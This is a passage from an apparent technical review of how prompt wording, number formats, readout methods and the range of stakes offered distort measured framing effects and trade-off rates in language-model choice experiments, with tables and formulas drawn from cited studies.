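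The two-card and four-card conditions are easier to compare because they used the same format. From two cards to four, the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 235B and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini. Adding cards filled with neutral detail would test the effect of reading more text, but nobody has done this with these scenarios.

On the four original scenarios, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had gaps of no more than 2 points whenever they could open cards, so an experimenter who used only those scenarios would have concluded that neither model showed framing effects. On the mirrored scenarios, their gaps were 7 to 29 points. Almost all of the difference came from the outbreak worded as "400 people will die for certain", where GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of runs with cards and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario.

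This scenario closely resembles the published problem, so the models may have been repeating a pattern from their training data. Models can produce the human pattern when asked for it. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) asked several models to predict the choices of 1,648 people who had taken such tests in a chat, and the predictions showed the same biases as the people. But the mention of deaths may also have had an effect, as it may have had in the exchange rates between lives. The two outbreak versions are also not perfect complements, since one states only how many people survive and the other that 400 die. Mandel's objection applies here too. One paraphrase says "exactly 200", but Chandramouli and Gernand report only how far the gaps varied across wordings, not the gap for that one.

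Without cards, a model's gap differed by 7 to 50 points between the original wording and its paraphrases, depending on the model, so the direction of the framing effect is much better established than its size. Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. Those who opened at most one card chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. The students saw each topic in only one frame and always in the same order, so the effect of the frame can't be separated from the effects of topic and order.

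### Reasoning models and reversed payoffs

None of those six models reasoned before answering. Ge and colleagues compared reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with conversational ones, such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their 20 models included open-weight models at different stages of training. The researchers built 324 questions from three pairs of gambles, either stating the payoffs outright or presenting them as a history of past results, and asked each model every question ten times.

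The models fell into two groups. The choices of the leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an agent that always maximises expected payoff, and hardly changed with the order of the options or between gains and losses. The choices of the leading conversational models correlated with that agent's at less than 0.5 and changed with both. Pairs of open models from the same family, one of them trained for mathematical reasoning, differed in the same way, which suggests that this training is the main cause.

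However, Ge and colleagues meant something different by framing. Their loss version does not describe the same outcomes in other words. It turns winnings into losses, so that an 80% chance of winning 5,000 becomes an 80% chance of losing 5,000, and a certain 3,500 won becomes a certain 3,500 lost. They measured consistency between the two as

`1 - average of |p(gain) - (1 - p(loss))|`

where p is the share of answers that choose one particular option of the pair. A perfect score requires the preference to reverse completely when gains become losses.

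A payoff maximiser reverses in this way. When the choice is between gains, it takes the gamble, because an 80% chance of 5,000 is worth 4,000 on average, more than the certain 3,500. When the choice is between losses, it takes the certain loss of 3,500 for the same reason. A person who takes the certain gain and then gambles to avoid the certain loss also reverses and earns a perfect score, although this is the pattern behind the 600-lives effect. A model that always picks the certain option scores zero, yet it would show no framing effect in the 600-lives problem. This may be why Ge and colleagues found, to their surprise, that people were less sensitive to the frame than conversational models.

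The results are good evidence that these reasoning models calculate expected payoffs, but weak evidence that rewording a fixed outcome doesn't affect their choices. In the 600-lives problem, both options have an expected 200 survivors, so wording could still break the tie. In a series of choices with varying stakes, though, most of the stakes are far from a tie, so a model that calculates payoffs should switch options near 200 in both frames.

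### When the answer holds and the probability moves

TypeSafe AI's Jev selects from a list of options instead of writing text, and assigns each one a probability. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) ran classic tests of human biases on version 1.13.0 between 30 September and 5 October 2026. In a problem derived from Tversky and Kahneman's, Jev chose the certain option in all 500 runs with gain wording and in 485 of 500 with loss wording. All 15 exceptions occurred when the risky option came first.

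Switching from gain to loss wording barely changed Jev's choices, with the share of safe ones falling from 100% to 97%. But it raised the probability Jev gave the risky option by an average of 34 percentage points. We can estimate these probabilities from the confidence scores, which for two options equal twice the larger probability minus one. Confidence was about 90% under gain wording, which implies a probability near 5% for the risky option, and 16% to 25% under loss wording, which implies about 40%.

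Jev always answers with the more probable option, so it never chooses an option with a 40% probability. Language models at a temperature of 0 do the same. A model that draws its answer at random from the same probabilities would choose the risky option in 40% of runs, and the framing gap would be about 34 points instead of 3. How an experimenter reads the answers can therefore affect the size of a framing gap more than the choice of model does.

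The effect on a trade-off rate depends on the method. If the experimenter varies the stake until the answer flips, answers and probabilities should give the same switch point, because the answer flips where the probability crosses one half. A shift in probability that leaves the answer unchanged at one stake flips it at another. Rates from fitted utilities are more sensitive to such shifts because the fit uses the size of every probability. In the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used, a 95% preference means that the two mean utilities differ by 1.64 combined standard deviations, and a 60% preference by only 0.25. If an experimenter fitted Jev's probabilities, loss wording would remove about 85% of the utility difference. If the fit used only the answers, the loss-worded choices would still look like a strong preference, and the unanimous gain-worded ones would show only that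 the difference was large.

Using only the answers hides the shift in probabilities. In an edited version of the problem, loss wording lowered the probability of the risky option by 11 points on average, while all 1,000 answers stayed with the certain one. Subtracting a typical framing effect from the probabilities would not work, because the sign of the effect depended on the scenario. Imperatrice and colleagues also note that probabilities can matter directly. For example, a customer-service system that handles requests automatically at 80% or above, and otherwise passes them to a person, would act differently at 77% than at 83%, although the preferred answer is the same.

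### From percentage points to a switch point

A framing gap is the vertical distance between two choice curves at one stake, while a trade-off rate depends on the horizontal distance between the points where the curves cross 50%. Converting the first into the second requires the steepness of the curves, which we can't estimate from an experiment with fixed stakes.

Even without a slope, we can tell that the amount offered lies between the two switch points if more than half of the answers are safe under gain wording and fewer than half under loss wording. This assumes that safe choices become more common when the safe option saves more. Averaged over the four topics, GPT-4.1 without cards gave 100% safe answers under gain wording and 38% under loss wording, so the amount offered lies between its switch points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 97% and 70%, both switch points lie below the amount offered,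 and the gap between the percentages alone does not show how far apart the switch points are.

The size of a gap also depends on where the curve starts. Chandramouli and Gernand estimated that loss wording shifted Gemini 2.5 Flash's log-odds of a safe choice by -2.1 both without cards and with four cards, but the gap over all versions of the scenarios fell from 30 points without cards to 8 with four. The next table shows how the same shift can produce very different gaps.

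| Safe choices under gain wording | Safe choices after a shift of -2.1 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 39 |
| 90% | 52% | 38 |
| 97% | 80% | 17 |
| 99% | 92% | 7 |

To turn the shift into a change in the rate, assume a steepness of `b = 5` and treat the number of people saved for certain as the stake. If 97% of answers are safe when that number is 200, the log-odds are about 3.5, and the switch point under gain wording is 200 / exp(3.5/5), or about 100 people. With `d = -2.1`, loss wording multiplies it by

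`exp(-d/b) = exp(2.1/5) = 1.52`

so the certain program would have to save about 152 people before the model was as likely to choose it as the gamble. If the slope did not change, the factor is still 1.52 with four cards, and the smaller gap does not mean that the rate has become any steadier. The confidence interval for the shift with four cards, from -3.4 to -0.7, allows a factor between 1.2 and 2.0. Jev's probabilities imply a shift of about 2.5 in log-odds, and at the same assumed slope a factor of about 1.65, from answers that barely changed.

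With `b = 2` the factor is 2.9 instead of 1.52, and real slopes may differ by more than that. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to choices between a certain sum and a gamble. They found that Qwen3-4B switched sharply between the two options near the point of equal expected payoff when it reasoned first. Models answering without reasoning often gave nearly flat curves.

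The formula also fails if the curve flattens for losses, as GPT-4.1's may. Ge and colleagues fitted GPT-4.1's decisiveness at 205 for gains and 0.01 for losses, the lowest value they allowed, so its choices between stated losses barely depended on the amounts. They warn against taking such boundary values literally, but a curve that flat may have no usable switch point.

### Buying and selling the same mug

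In a sale, the buyer gains an object and the seller loses one. People usually ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Economists call this the endowment effect and measure it as the difference between the willingness to accept (the lowest selling price) and the willingness to pay (the highest buying price). Loss aversion is a natural explanation. If losing a mug weighs λ times as much as gaining one, and the money counts the same either way, the selling price is λ times the buying price.

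Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 models to price small objects such as a plain ceramic mug, a notebook and a travel umbrella. In the selling question, the model was told it had just received the new item and had to state the minimum price it would accept. In the buying question, it was told it did not own the item and had to state the maximum it would pay. Both questions used the same object descriptions.

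Every model tested showed a reversed gap, with buying prices higher than selling prices. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B had an average selling price of $5.17 and an average buying price of $7.89, about 1.5 times as high. An agent that traded at those limits could lose $2.72 on each object it bought and sold again, whereas a person with the usual endowment effect would mostly fail to trade.

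On the simple account above, Qwen3-4B's prices would need a λ of 0.66, meaning that losses weigh less than gains. But the same model had a coefficient close to one in coin-flip gambles, so reversed loss aversion is not a convincing explanation. Tak and colleagues considered whether the model took selling as a sign that it wanted to get rid of the item. The average selling price was $3.84 when the question said this explicitly, and $4.13 when the item was an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy. Both prices were lower than the original $5.17, which was already below the buying price.

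Tak and colleagues suggest instead that training to be helpful leads models to name a fair price rather than guard their own interests. This would explain a low selling price, but it doesn't obviously explain a buying price above it, and they did not test the idea directly. The reversal persisted when they steered Qwen3-4B towards sadness or disgust, either by prompt or by changing its internal activations. In all four conditions, the buying price was 1.5 to 2.5 times the selling price.

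These prices come from direct questions, not a series of choices, so there is no choice curve and no slope to convert with. The buying and selling questions are also less equivalent than the two wordings of the 600-lives problem, because owning a mug is a real difference in circumstances. Under standard economic theory, that difference should have almost no effect on the price of something that costs a few dollars. Yet a researcher who wanted Qwen3-4B's rate between mugs and money would get an answer about 50% higher by asking for a buying price than by asking for a selling price.

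## Numerals, number words and verbal scales

Gain and loss wording describes the same amounts from different starting points. An experimenter can also keep the description the same and change only how an amount is written. Four such changes differ in how much of the question they preserve, though researchers often group them together.

| Change | Example | What happens to the quantity |
|---|---|---|
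| Digits to words | "100 euros" becomes "one hundred euros" | Nothing |
| Exact amount to verbal grade | "pain of 7 out of 10" becomes "very intense pain" | The reader has to supply it |
| Amount to percentage | "€20 off a €200 room" becomes "10% off a €200 room" | The value is the same, but the reader has to work it out |
| One unit or currency to another | "€5" becomes "500 cents", or a sum in yen | The value is the same, but the figure is different |

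Writing a number in words instead of digits changes neither the number nor the unit, so any shift it causes in a trade-off rate is an artifact. Switching from euros to cents, or from hours to minutes, preserves the value but changes the number in the prompt. Replacing the number with a verbal grade makes the question vaguer, so a different answer may be reasonable.

### Pain in ten steps and in eight words

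The points game of Keeling and colleagues graded pain in words as well as numbers. The model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, but picking 3 also brought pain. On the numeric scale, 10 was the worst pain imaginable. The eight verbal grades were extremely mild, very mild, mild, moderate, intense, very intense, extremely intense and excruciating. A second experiment attached pleasure to option 2 instead, with "exhilarating" as the top grade.

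Each version ran 50 times at a temperature of 1. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, all nine models picked 3 in all 50 runs, so they could follow the rules of the game. The next table shows where most runs stopped picking three points. An entry of "2 to 3" means that most runs picked three points at a rating of 2 but not at 3.

| Model | Pain, numbers | Pain, words | Pleasure, numbers | Pleasure, words |
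|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 to 3 | mild to moderate | above 10 | above exhilarating |
| GPT-4o | 2 to 3 | below extremely mild | 4 to 5 | moderate to intense |
| Command R+ | 5 to 6 | intense to very intense | 4 to 5 | moderate to intense |
| GPT-4o mini | below 1 | below extremely mild | below 1 | wavers from mild to intense |
| Llama 3.1 405B | above 10 | above excruciating | above 10 | above exhilarating |

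Some entries obscure irregular results. Cohere's Command R+ took the pleasure in 29 of 50 runs at a rating of 1 but in only 12 at a rating of 2. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain and passed up pleasure at nearly every level in both formats, and Llama 3.1 8B answered erratically throughout.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o have the same switch point when pain is given as a number, but they differ widely when it is described in words. At "extremely mild", Claude took the three points in all 50 runs and GPT-4o took them in five. No single mapping from words to numbers, such as "moderate" to 4 or 5, could make the numeric and verbal results agree for both models.

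The direction of the format effect also depends on the model. GPT-4o gave up points more readily when the pain was described in words, while Llama 3.1 405B did so more readily when it was given as a number. Llama gave up the three points in 18 runs at a pain of 9 and 16 runs at a pain of 10, but never for a verbal grade, even "excruciating".

Keeling and colleagues did not compare the two scales quantitatively, because one has ten steps and the other eight. They had kept the verbal scale short because neighbouring grades become hard to tell apart when there are more of them. A finer verbal scale would not have made the two comparable, because we don't know how many numeric points equal one verbal grade. GPT-4o's slopes in their regressions, -1.61 per point of numeric pain and -0.76 per verbal grade, therefore can't be compared directly. The factors used elsewhere to express an artifact as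 a ratio need a common unit, which these scales lack. We can check whether a model switches somewhere on each scale, but we can't calculate the factor by which the switch point moved.

Avoidance of pain did not always increase with the intended intensity of the verbal grades. Command R+ avoided the pain in 45 runs at "very intense" and 49 at "extremely intense", but took the three points in every valid run at "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues suspect that the model did not distinguish between the words as intended.

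Words can also bring in associations that numbers lack. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 154 of 400 runs when the pleasure was described in words and in one of 500 when it was described in numbers, although the numeric scale went up to the most pleasurable experience imaginable. One of its refusals mentioned addictive substances. An experimenter who counted such refusals as choices would mistake a safety response to the word "intense" for a preference about pleasure.

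### The same prompts inside one model

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, gave these prompts to Gemma-2-9B-it, a small open-weight model from Google. They repeated the game with 50 runs per level, then examined the model's internal activations. Gemma avoided the pain almost completely in both formats. It picked the pleasurable option in 97.8% of valid runs when the intensity was a number, but in only 0.25% when it was a word.

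No adjustment of the scales can explain this gap. Only 14 of the 500 numeric runs did not pick the pleasure, so even if all 14 were at the lowest rating, most runs at a rating of 1 still picked it. Only one of the 400 verbal runs picked the pleasure. Gemma's choices therefore rank a pleasure of 1 out of 10 above an exhilarating one. The switch point is below the bottom of the numeric scale and above the top of the verbal scale, which is the largest format effect possible in this design.

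The model may be adding the rating to the points, though this has not been tested. Two points plus a pleasure rated 5 would total seven, against three for the other option, whereas a word like "intense" cannot be added. GPT-4o mini's choices also fit this explanation, since it took the pleasure in 45 of 50 runs at a rating of 1 but in only one of 50 at "extremely mild". An experimenter could test this by rating the pleasure out of 100. A model that adds would take a pleasure of 5 out of 100 as readily as one of 5 out of 10.

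Bianco and Shiller used linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to recover a property from a model's activations, to look for the intensity of the pleasure. In the first 16 of Gemma's 42 layers, the best probes recovered the numeric rating with an R² (share of variation explained) of 0.87 and the order of the verbal grades with a rank correlation of 0.86. The model's activations therefore seem to have contained the grades, even though the grades did not affect its choices. This evidence is limited because they scored the probes on the same prompts they used for training, which inflates the scores.

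They also tried to change the choice directly by adding to the activations a direction that separates pleasure prompts from pain prompts. Small additions had almost no effect, but very large ones, at the most effective place they found, shifted the log-odds of picking 2 over 3 by about two in either direction. The model may represent the difference between pain and pleasure clearly but use it little at that point in the computation.

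Training a probe on the numeric prompts and applying it to the verbal ones would be the most important test for trade-off rates, but it is left for later work. If the probe transferred, "very intense" and "7" would share an internal scale, and the disagreement between the two formats would have to arise where the model turns that scale into a choice.

### Part quantity, part string of characters

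A language model learns numbers from text, where "911" may be a quantity, a telephone number or the name of a car. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Each model rated the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1.

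They then tried to predict the ratings from two kinds of distance between numbers. The numeric distance is based on the difference between the numbers' logarithms, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. The edit distance is the smallest number of characters you have to change, add or delete to turn one number into the other. By edit distance, 100 and 200 are close (one change), and 199 and 200 are far apart (three).

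On average, the numeric distance and the edit distance together explained 73% of the variation in the ratings. The numeric distance alone explained 61%, and the edit distance alone 21%. Wrapping the numbers in `int()`, the programming notation for a whole number, lowered the edit distance's share to 16%, so the characters still had some influence. Wrapping them in `str()`, the notation for text, raised it to 31%. All six models read each of these numbers as a single token, so the resemblance between 100 and 200 cannot come from shared tokens.

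Marjieh and colleagues then put the two distances in conflict. In one prompt, they asked for a compound at 785 parts per million and offered test tubes with 685 and 791. The correct answer is 791 because it is numerically closer, but 685 shares more digits with 785.

| Model | Wrong choices, three-digit numbers | Wrong choices, five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.4% | 19.0% |
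| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9% | 47.0% |

GPT-4o was among the models that most strongly treated numbers as strings when rating their similarity, and edit distance alone explained 36% of the variance in its ratings. Yet it almost never chose the wrong tube, so a test of how a model represents numbers may be a poor predictor of whether its choices suffer.

In a trade-off question, this confusion should matter most when both options state an amount, such as 100 lives in one country and 200 in another. It could also make a choice curve jump where the digits change but the value barely does, such as between €999 and €1,000. That might contribute to the dips in DeepSeek V3's acceptance of refunds at exactly €10, €100 and €1,000, though nobody has tested the connection.

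### What a model can read and what it can use

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, measured models' information about size separately from their answers. They asked seven open-weight models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, which of two numbers was larger. When one number was in scientific notation and the other was not, for example 5.7 × 10² and 580, the models answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A probe on their activations identified the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation.

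In one of these models, Mistral 7B, a single probe for the logarithm of a number recovered the number with a median error of 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19% on scientific papers. The refunds in the waiting scenario of Cedro and colleagues rose in steps of about 10%. If Mistral used numbers with the same error as the probe, it would be off by about a quarter of a step at 2.3% and nearly two steps at 19%. Those errors are too small to explain answers that are barely better than guesses, so the failure probably occurs between representing the size and producing the answer.

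A probe trained only on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation, with an R² of 0.56, and one trained only on scientific notation reached just 0.34 on decimals. The model encodes size in both notations, but not in exactly the same way. Two of the models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, almost always named the second number, whatever the values were, so a switch point from either would reflect the order of the options.

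The larger models did better. GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the comparisons correctly, but it erred more often when the numbers were close. Experimenters offer close amounts near a switch point, so mixing notations there is a bad idea even if the model makes few mistakes overall. Yuchi and colleagues did not test number words, and their probes show what information is present but not that the model uses it.

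### Spelled-out numbers

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, compared digits with number words, but only in the models' internal activations. They put the numbers from one to nine, in both forms, into sentences about counting, comparing, adding and so on, and extracted the activations from BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and a version of Qwen2.5 further trained on mathematics.

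Digits and number words, such as "3" and "three", occupied separate regions inside the models, but the numbers were arranged in much the same way within each region. In the mathematical model, odd and even numbers also separated along one direction, whether written as digits or words.

This pattern suggests how spelling out amounts might affect switch points. If a model reads size along one direction, and number words sit a fixed distance from digits along it, spelling out the amounts would shift the choice curve without changing its slope, like the constant `d` in the choice-curve formula. If the separation is at right angles to that direction, spelling them out should have no effect. Hu and colleagues' results do not settle which is the case, and they cover only single-digit numbers in models not trained as chat assistants.

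People use numbers loosely, which is another reason to expect an effect. Someone who says a coffee cost a million dollars means it was expensive. People also tend to hear $50 as "about 50" and $48 as exactly 48, which linguists call the pragmatic halo. If a model treated "one hundred euros" as a rough figure, its choices might respond less sharply to the amount, which would flatten the curve.

The available evidence does not support the idea that language models read round numbers loosely, as people tend to. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro short dialogues about the price of a kettle, a watch or a laptop. The models estimated how likely various true prices were, given what the buyer had said. They mostly took the stated price more literally than people did. They even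 reversed the halo effect, in which people read round numbers less exactly than sharp ones, by favouring exact readings of round numbers.

This happened even though the models knew roughly what such items cost. Their estimates of usual prices correlated with people's at about 0.9, but their interpretations of what the buyer meant correlated at only 0.37 to 0.53. A worked example of how to reason about the speaker's intentions raised the correlations for interpretation to between 0.56 and 0.60. Despite the paper's title, Tsvilodub and colleagues wrote every price in digits, so models may still read spelled-out numbers more loosely.

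No published experiment appears to have compared the effects of digits and spelled-out numbers on a switch point. An experimenter could offer a refund for an hour's wait as "5 euros" in one condition and "five euros" in the other. Both conditions have to use the word "euros", because replacing "€5" with "five euros" also changes how the currency is written. The refunds should include both round and awkward amounts, all in whole euros, since "five euros and thirty-two cents" splits one figure into two. The length of the wait can also be written in digits or words, giving four combinations that would show whether a mismatch in format between the refund and the wait matters in itself.

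How many runs this needs follows from the choice curve. If the refunds rise in steps whose logarithms differ by `s`, and each refund gets `n` runs, the standard error of the logarithm of the switch point is roughly

`√(s / (n b))`

With 10% steps, five runs per refund and a steepness of `b = 2`, the standard error of the log trade-off rate is about 0.10. Two conditions then have to differ by more than a factor of about 1.3 for the difference to stand out from sampling noise. With fifty runs per refund, that factor falls to about 1.09. A small study that found no difference therefore could not rule out a shift of 20%.

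### When the figure changes and the value does not

Money illusion is economists' term for the tendency to judge money by its nominal amount rather than by what it can buy. Someone whose pay rises by 3% while prices rise by 5% may feel better off despite being able to buy less. A language model could show the same tendency if its choices depended partly on the figure in the prompt. Stating the same value in euros or cents, in different currencies, or as an amount or a percentage would then give different trade-off rates.

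A small extension of the choice-curve formula shows how large the effect could be. Let `V` be the value of the refund in euros, `F` the figure that appears in the prompt, and `m` the share of the model's response that follows the figure:

`log-odds = b [(1 - m) ln V + m ln F - ln r*]`

When the prompt uses euros, `F` equals `V` and the switch point is `r*`, as before. If another unit multiplies the figure by `k`, so that `F = kV`, the switch point in euros becomes

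`V = r* × k^(-m)`

A model with `m = 0` responds only to the value, and one with `m = 1` responds only to the figure. The steepness `b` cancels out, so a steeper curve doesn't reduce this artifact, though it does reduce the effect of a fixed shift in the log-odds. The table applies the formula to GPT-4o's price of €5.32 for an hour's wait, using an illustrative, unmeasured `m = 0.1`.

| How the refund is stated | `k` | Factor on the switch point | €5.32 becomes |
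|---|---|---|---|
| Digits or words, in euros | 1 | 1.00 | €5.32 |
| Cents | 100 | 0.63 | €3.36 |
| Yen, at 160 yen to the euro | 160 | 0.60 | €3.20 |
| Percentage of a €1,000 payment | 0.1 | 1.26 | €6.70 |

Even if a model's response were nine-tenths correct, its price in cents would be more than a third lower than its price in euros. The effect runs in the opposite direction for a refund of 0.532%, which looks small, so the model would accept only a larger one.

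Cents are the cleanest test of money illusion because the conversion factor is always 100. Other currencies add two complications. Unless the prompt states the exchange rate, a model whose rate is 20% out will give a switch point that is 20% out, even with no money illusion. A price in yen also suggests that the user is in Japan, and a model may reasonably take local wages and prices into account.

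Percentages raise a further problem when the options have different bases. Suppose one program saves 600 people out of 6,000 and another saves 500 out of 1,000. The first saves 100 more people, but the second saves a larger share, 50% against 10%. Because the conversion factor `k` differs between the options, switching to percentages can reverse a choice as well as change a rate. If the experimenter states only the percentages, the prompt no longer gives the number of lives saved, and the model's choice may be a sensible answer to a question about proportions.

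## The range of stakes offered

The range of amounts an experimenter offers can shift the measured switch point in two ways. A model that can see the other amounts, in a list or in earlier turns of the conversation, may judge each one by its place among them. The range can also affect the experimenter's estimate of the switch point from the model's answers, and this is the only possible effect when each question is asked in a fresh context.

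### How people judge an amount by its neighbours

Psychologists have studied range effects in people for decades. According to the range-frequency theory that Allen Parducci published in 1965, a person rates an item by how far it lies along the span of the set and by its rank within the set:

`J = w × (x - min) / (max - min) + (1 - w) × (rank - 1) / (n - 1)`

Here `J` is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1, `x` the item, `min` and `max` the smallest and largest items in the set, `n` the number of items, and `w` the weight of the span relative to the rank. In a list of refunds of €1, €2, €5, €10, €20, €50 and €100, the €20 refund lies only 19% of the way along the span, but it is larger than four of the six other refunds, so its rank term is 67%. With equal weights, its rating is 0.43. In a list of €1, €20, €40, €60, €80 and €100, which has the same ends, the rank term falls to 20% and the rating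 to 0.20, so the spacing of the amounts can matter as much as their span.

*Decision by sampling* (Stewart, Chater and Brown, 2006) proposes that people have no internal scale of value. To value an amount, a person compares it with a sample of other amounts, registering only whether it is larger or smaller than each, and its value is its rank in that sample. The sample includes amounts from the decision at hand and others remembered from everyday life. Most sums people come across are small, so going from £10 to £20 passes more remembered amounts than going from £1,010 to £1,020. That would explain why value grows more slowly as amounts rise.

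The theory implies that measured loss aversion depends on the ranges of gains and losses offered. Suppose an experimenter offers coin-flip gambles with gains of £4, £8 and so on up to £40, and losses of £2, £4 and so on up to £20. A loss of £12 is the sixth smallest of ten losses, but a gain of £12 is only the third smallest of ten gains. A person who valued amounts purely by rank would need a gain of £24 to make up for the £12 loss, and would seem to have a loss-aversion coefficient λ of 2. If the experimenter swapped the two ranges, a gain of £6 would make up for the same loss and λ would be 0.5.

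Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, tested this in four experiments that varied the gains and losses people saw, and reported that measured loss aversion vanished or reversed under some ranges. André and De Langhe (2021) objected that Walasek and Stewart had estimated λ from different gambles in each condition. Different gambles can give different estimates even if people would answer any given gamble the same way in every condition, so the range may have affected only the estimates. Walasek and colleagues replied in *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains* that the range does change which gambles people accept, and that estimates of λ are not a reliable measure of loss aversion. A later experiment also found range effects, but they were smaller and could weaken loss aversion without reversing it.

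*A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) is a theoretical paper on another kind of range, the gap between the prizes within one gamble. It analyses a price list in which every row offers a safer and a riskier gamble, and the chance of the better prize rises from row to row. Under the paper's axioms, the probability at which a person switches to the riskier gamble generally changes when that gamble's two prizes move further apart. One axiom already makes the weight on losses shrink as outcomes spread, so the theorem is a consequence of assuming range dependence and is not evidence for it.

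Differences in expected payoff can explain some of that change. Someone who maximises expected payoff prefers a gamble for £20 to a guaranteed £10 once the chance of winning exceeds one half, and a gamble for £30 once it exceeds one third. An experimenter who varies the prizes can therefore show an artifact, in people or in models, only if the switching point moves by more or less than the payoffs alone imply.

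### A list that pulls answers towards its middle

To see what a visible range could do to a trade-off rate, suppose that a model's answers to a price list are a compromise, 70% the true switch point and 30% the middle of the list, on a logarithmic scale:

`ln r(measured) = 0.7 × ln r(true) + 0.3 × ln M`

The middle `M` is the square root of the product of the smallest and largest amounts. The 30% is illustrative, since nobody has measured it in a language model.

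| List offered | Middle | Measured rate if the true rate is 10 | Measured rate if the true rate is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 10 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 to 100 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 to 1,000 | 100 | 20 | Below 10 (censored) |

The list from 1 to 100 returns the correct rate of 10 only because 10 is its middle. Researchers usually build a list around the result they expect, so a pull toward the middle will tend to produce that result. The same list gives a rate of two to one for a model whose true rate is one to one, so the range alone can create an apparent preference between two goods.

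The pull can also hide that a list misses the switch point. If the true rate is 5 and the list runs from 10 to 1,000, the measured rate is about 12, which looks like an ordinary switch point near the lower end of the list. A list can therefore be too narrow even when no answers are censored.

Multiplying every amount in the list by `k` multiplies the measured rate by `k` to the power 0.3. A steep choice curve does not prevent this, just as it does not prevent money illusion. Two lists are enough to estimate the pull, but only if the weight on the middle is the same for both. For example, if lists with middles of 10 and 100 give rates of 10 and 20, the weight is ln 2 / ln 10, or 0.30, and the first equation then gives the true rate.

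### Ratings with and without the other amounts in view

Marks and Vollberg provide the best evidence that seeing other amounts changes how models respond to each one. The two models they tested with all three presentations were GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5. For both, ratings of wins and losses grew as a power of the amount, with an exponent of at most 0.20 when each amount was shown in a fresh context and at least 0.87 when the whole list was shown.

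Seven more chat models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, rated the amounts in fresh contexts only. The powers for all nine models were between 0.01 and 0.37. GPT-4o mini's powers were 0.03 or less, so its ratings of a £12 win and a 20p win differed by at most about 13%. With powers that low, an artifact that raised one rating by 10% would multiply the matching amount by at least 24.

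In fresh contexts, eight of the nine models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put wins of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale and losses of the same size only about halfway down. People in the same task rate gains and losses roughly equally. A version of Llama 3.1 405B without assistant training showed the same lean towards gains. But Marks and Vollberg tested it earlier, with a different prompt, and treat the result as preliminary.

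These ratings can be turned into a trade-off rate by finding the win that a model rates as strongly as a £5 loss. The table gives that win for each presentation, calculated from the published curves.

| Model | Each amount alone | Earlier ratings in view | Whole list in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | £1.60 | £5.80 | £5.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | £2.20 | £4.00 | £5.00 |

For Kimi K2.5, the rate between losses and gains changes by a factor of 3.6 between the first column and the last, even though the amounts and rating scale are the same. When the amounts are rated alone, a win of £1.60 cancels a loss of £5, which would suggest that the model gives little weight to losses.

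The same models' choices do not suggest this lean towards gains. Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to choose between a gamble and a certain sum, and fitted loss-aversion coefficients between 0.88 and 1.59 across the nine models. People's coefficients are typically near 2. For Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, the coefficients were only slightly above 1, close to the rates from their whole-list ratings. Marks and Vollberg point out that a choice always involves comparing two outcomes, so comparison may remove the lean towards gains in both choices and whole-list ratings. Rates from isolated ratings and rates from choices are therefore not interchangeable, and a mismatch between them is not a sign that a model's feelings and decisions conflict.

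A second task used the same figures as percentage changes in stock prices and gave the same ordering. The powers were 0.26 to 0.43 when models rated each change alone, 0.52 to 0.68 when they could see their earlier ratings, and 0.98 to 0.99 when they rated the whole list together. Results were least stable when earlier ratings were visible. Some runs of a model then produced almost straight lines and others near-steps, so a rate taken from one long conversation might not recur in the next.

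Marks and Vollberg kept the same 20 amounts throughout, so their results show the effect of seeing a range but not of changing it. If models judged amounts purely by their place in the list, the largest win would always get the top rating. On the published curves, when the models see the whole list, Kimi K2.5 rates the largest win, £12, at about 50, the maximum, but GPT-5 nano rates it at only about 18. Some of GPT-5 nano's ratings may simply have repeated the amount. The quality checks, which look for such echoes, flagged more than a negligible number of ratings only in its whole-list condition. A list that ended at £120 would show whether Kimi K2.5's rating of £12 dropped.

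### Options judged within their own pair

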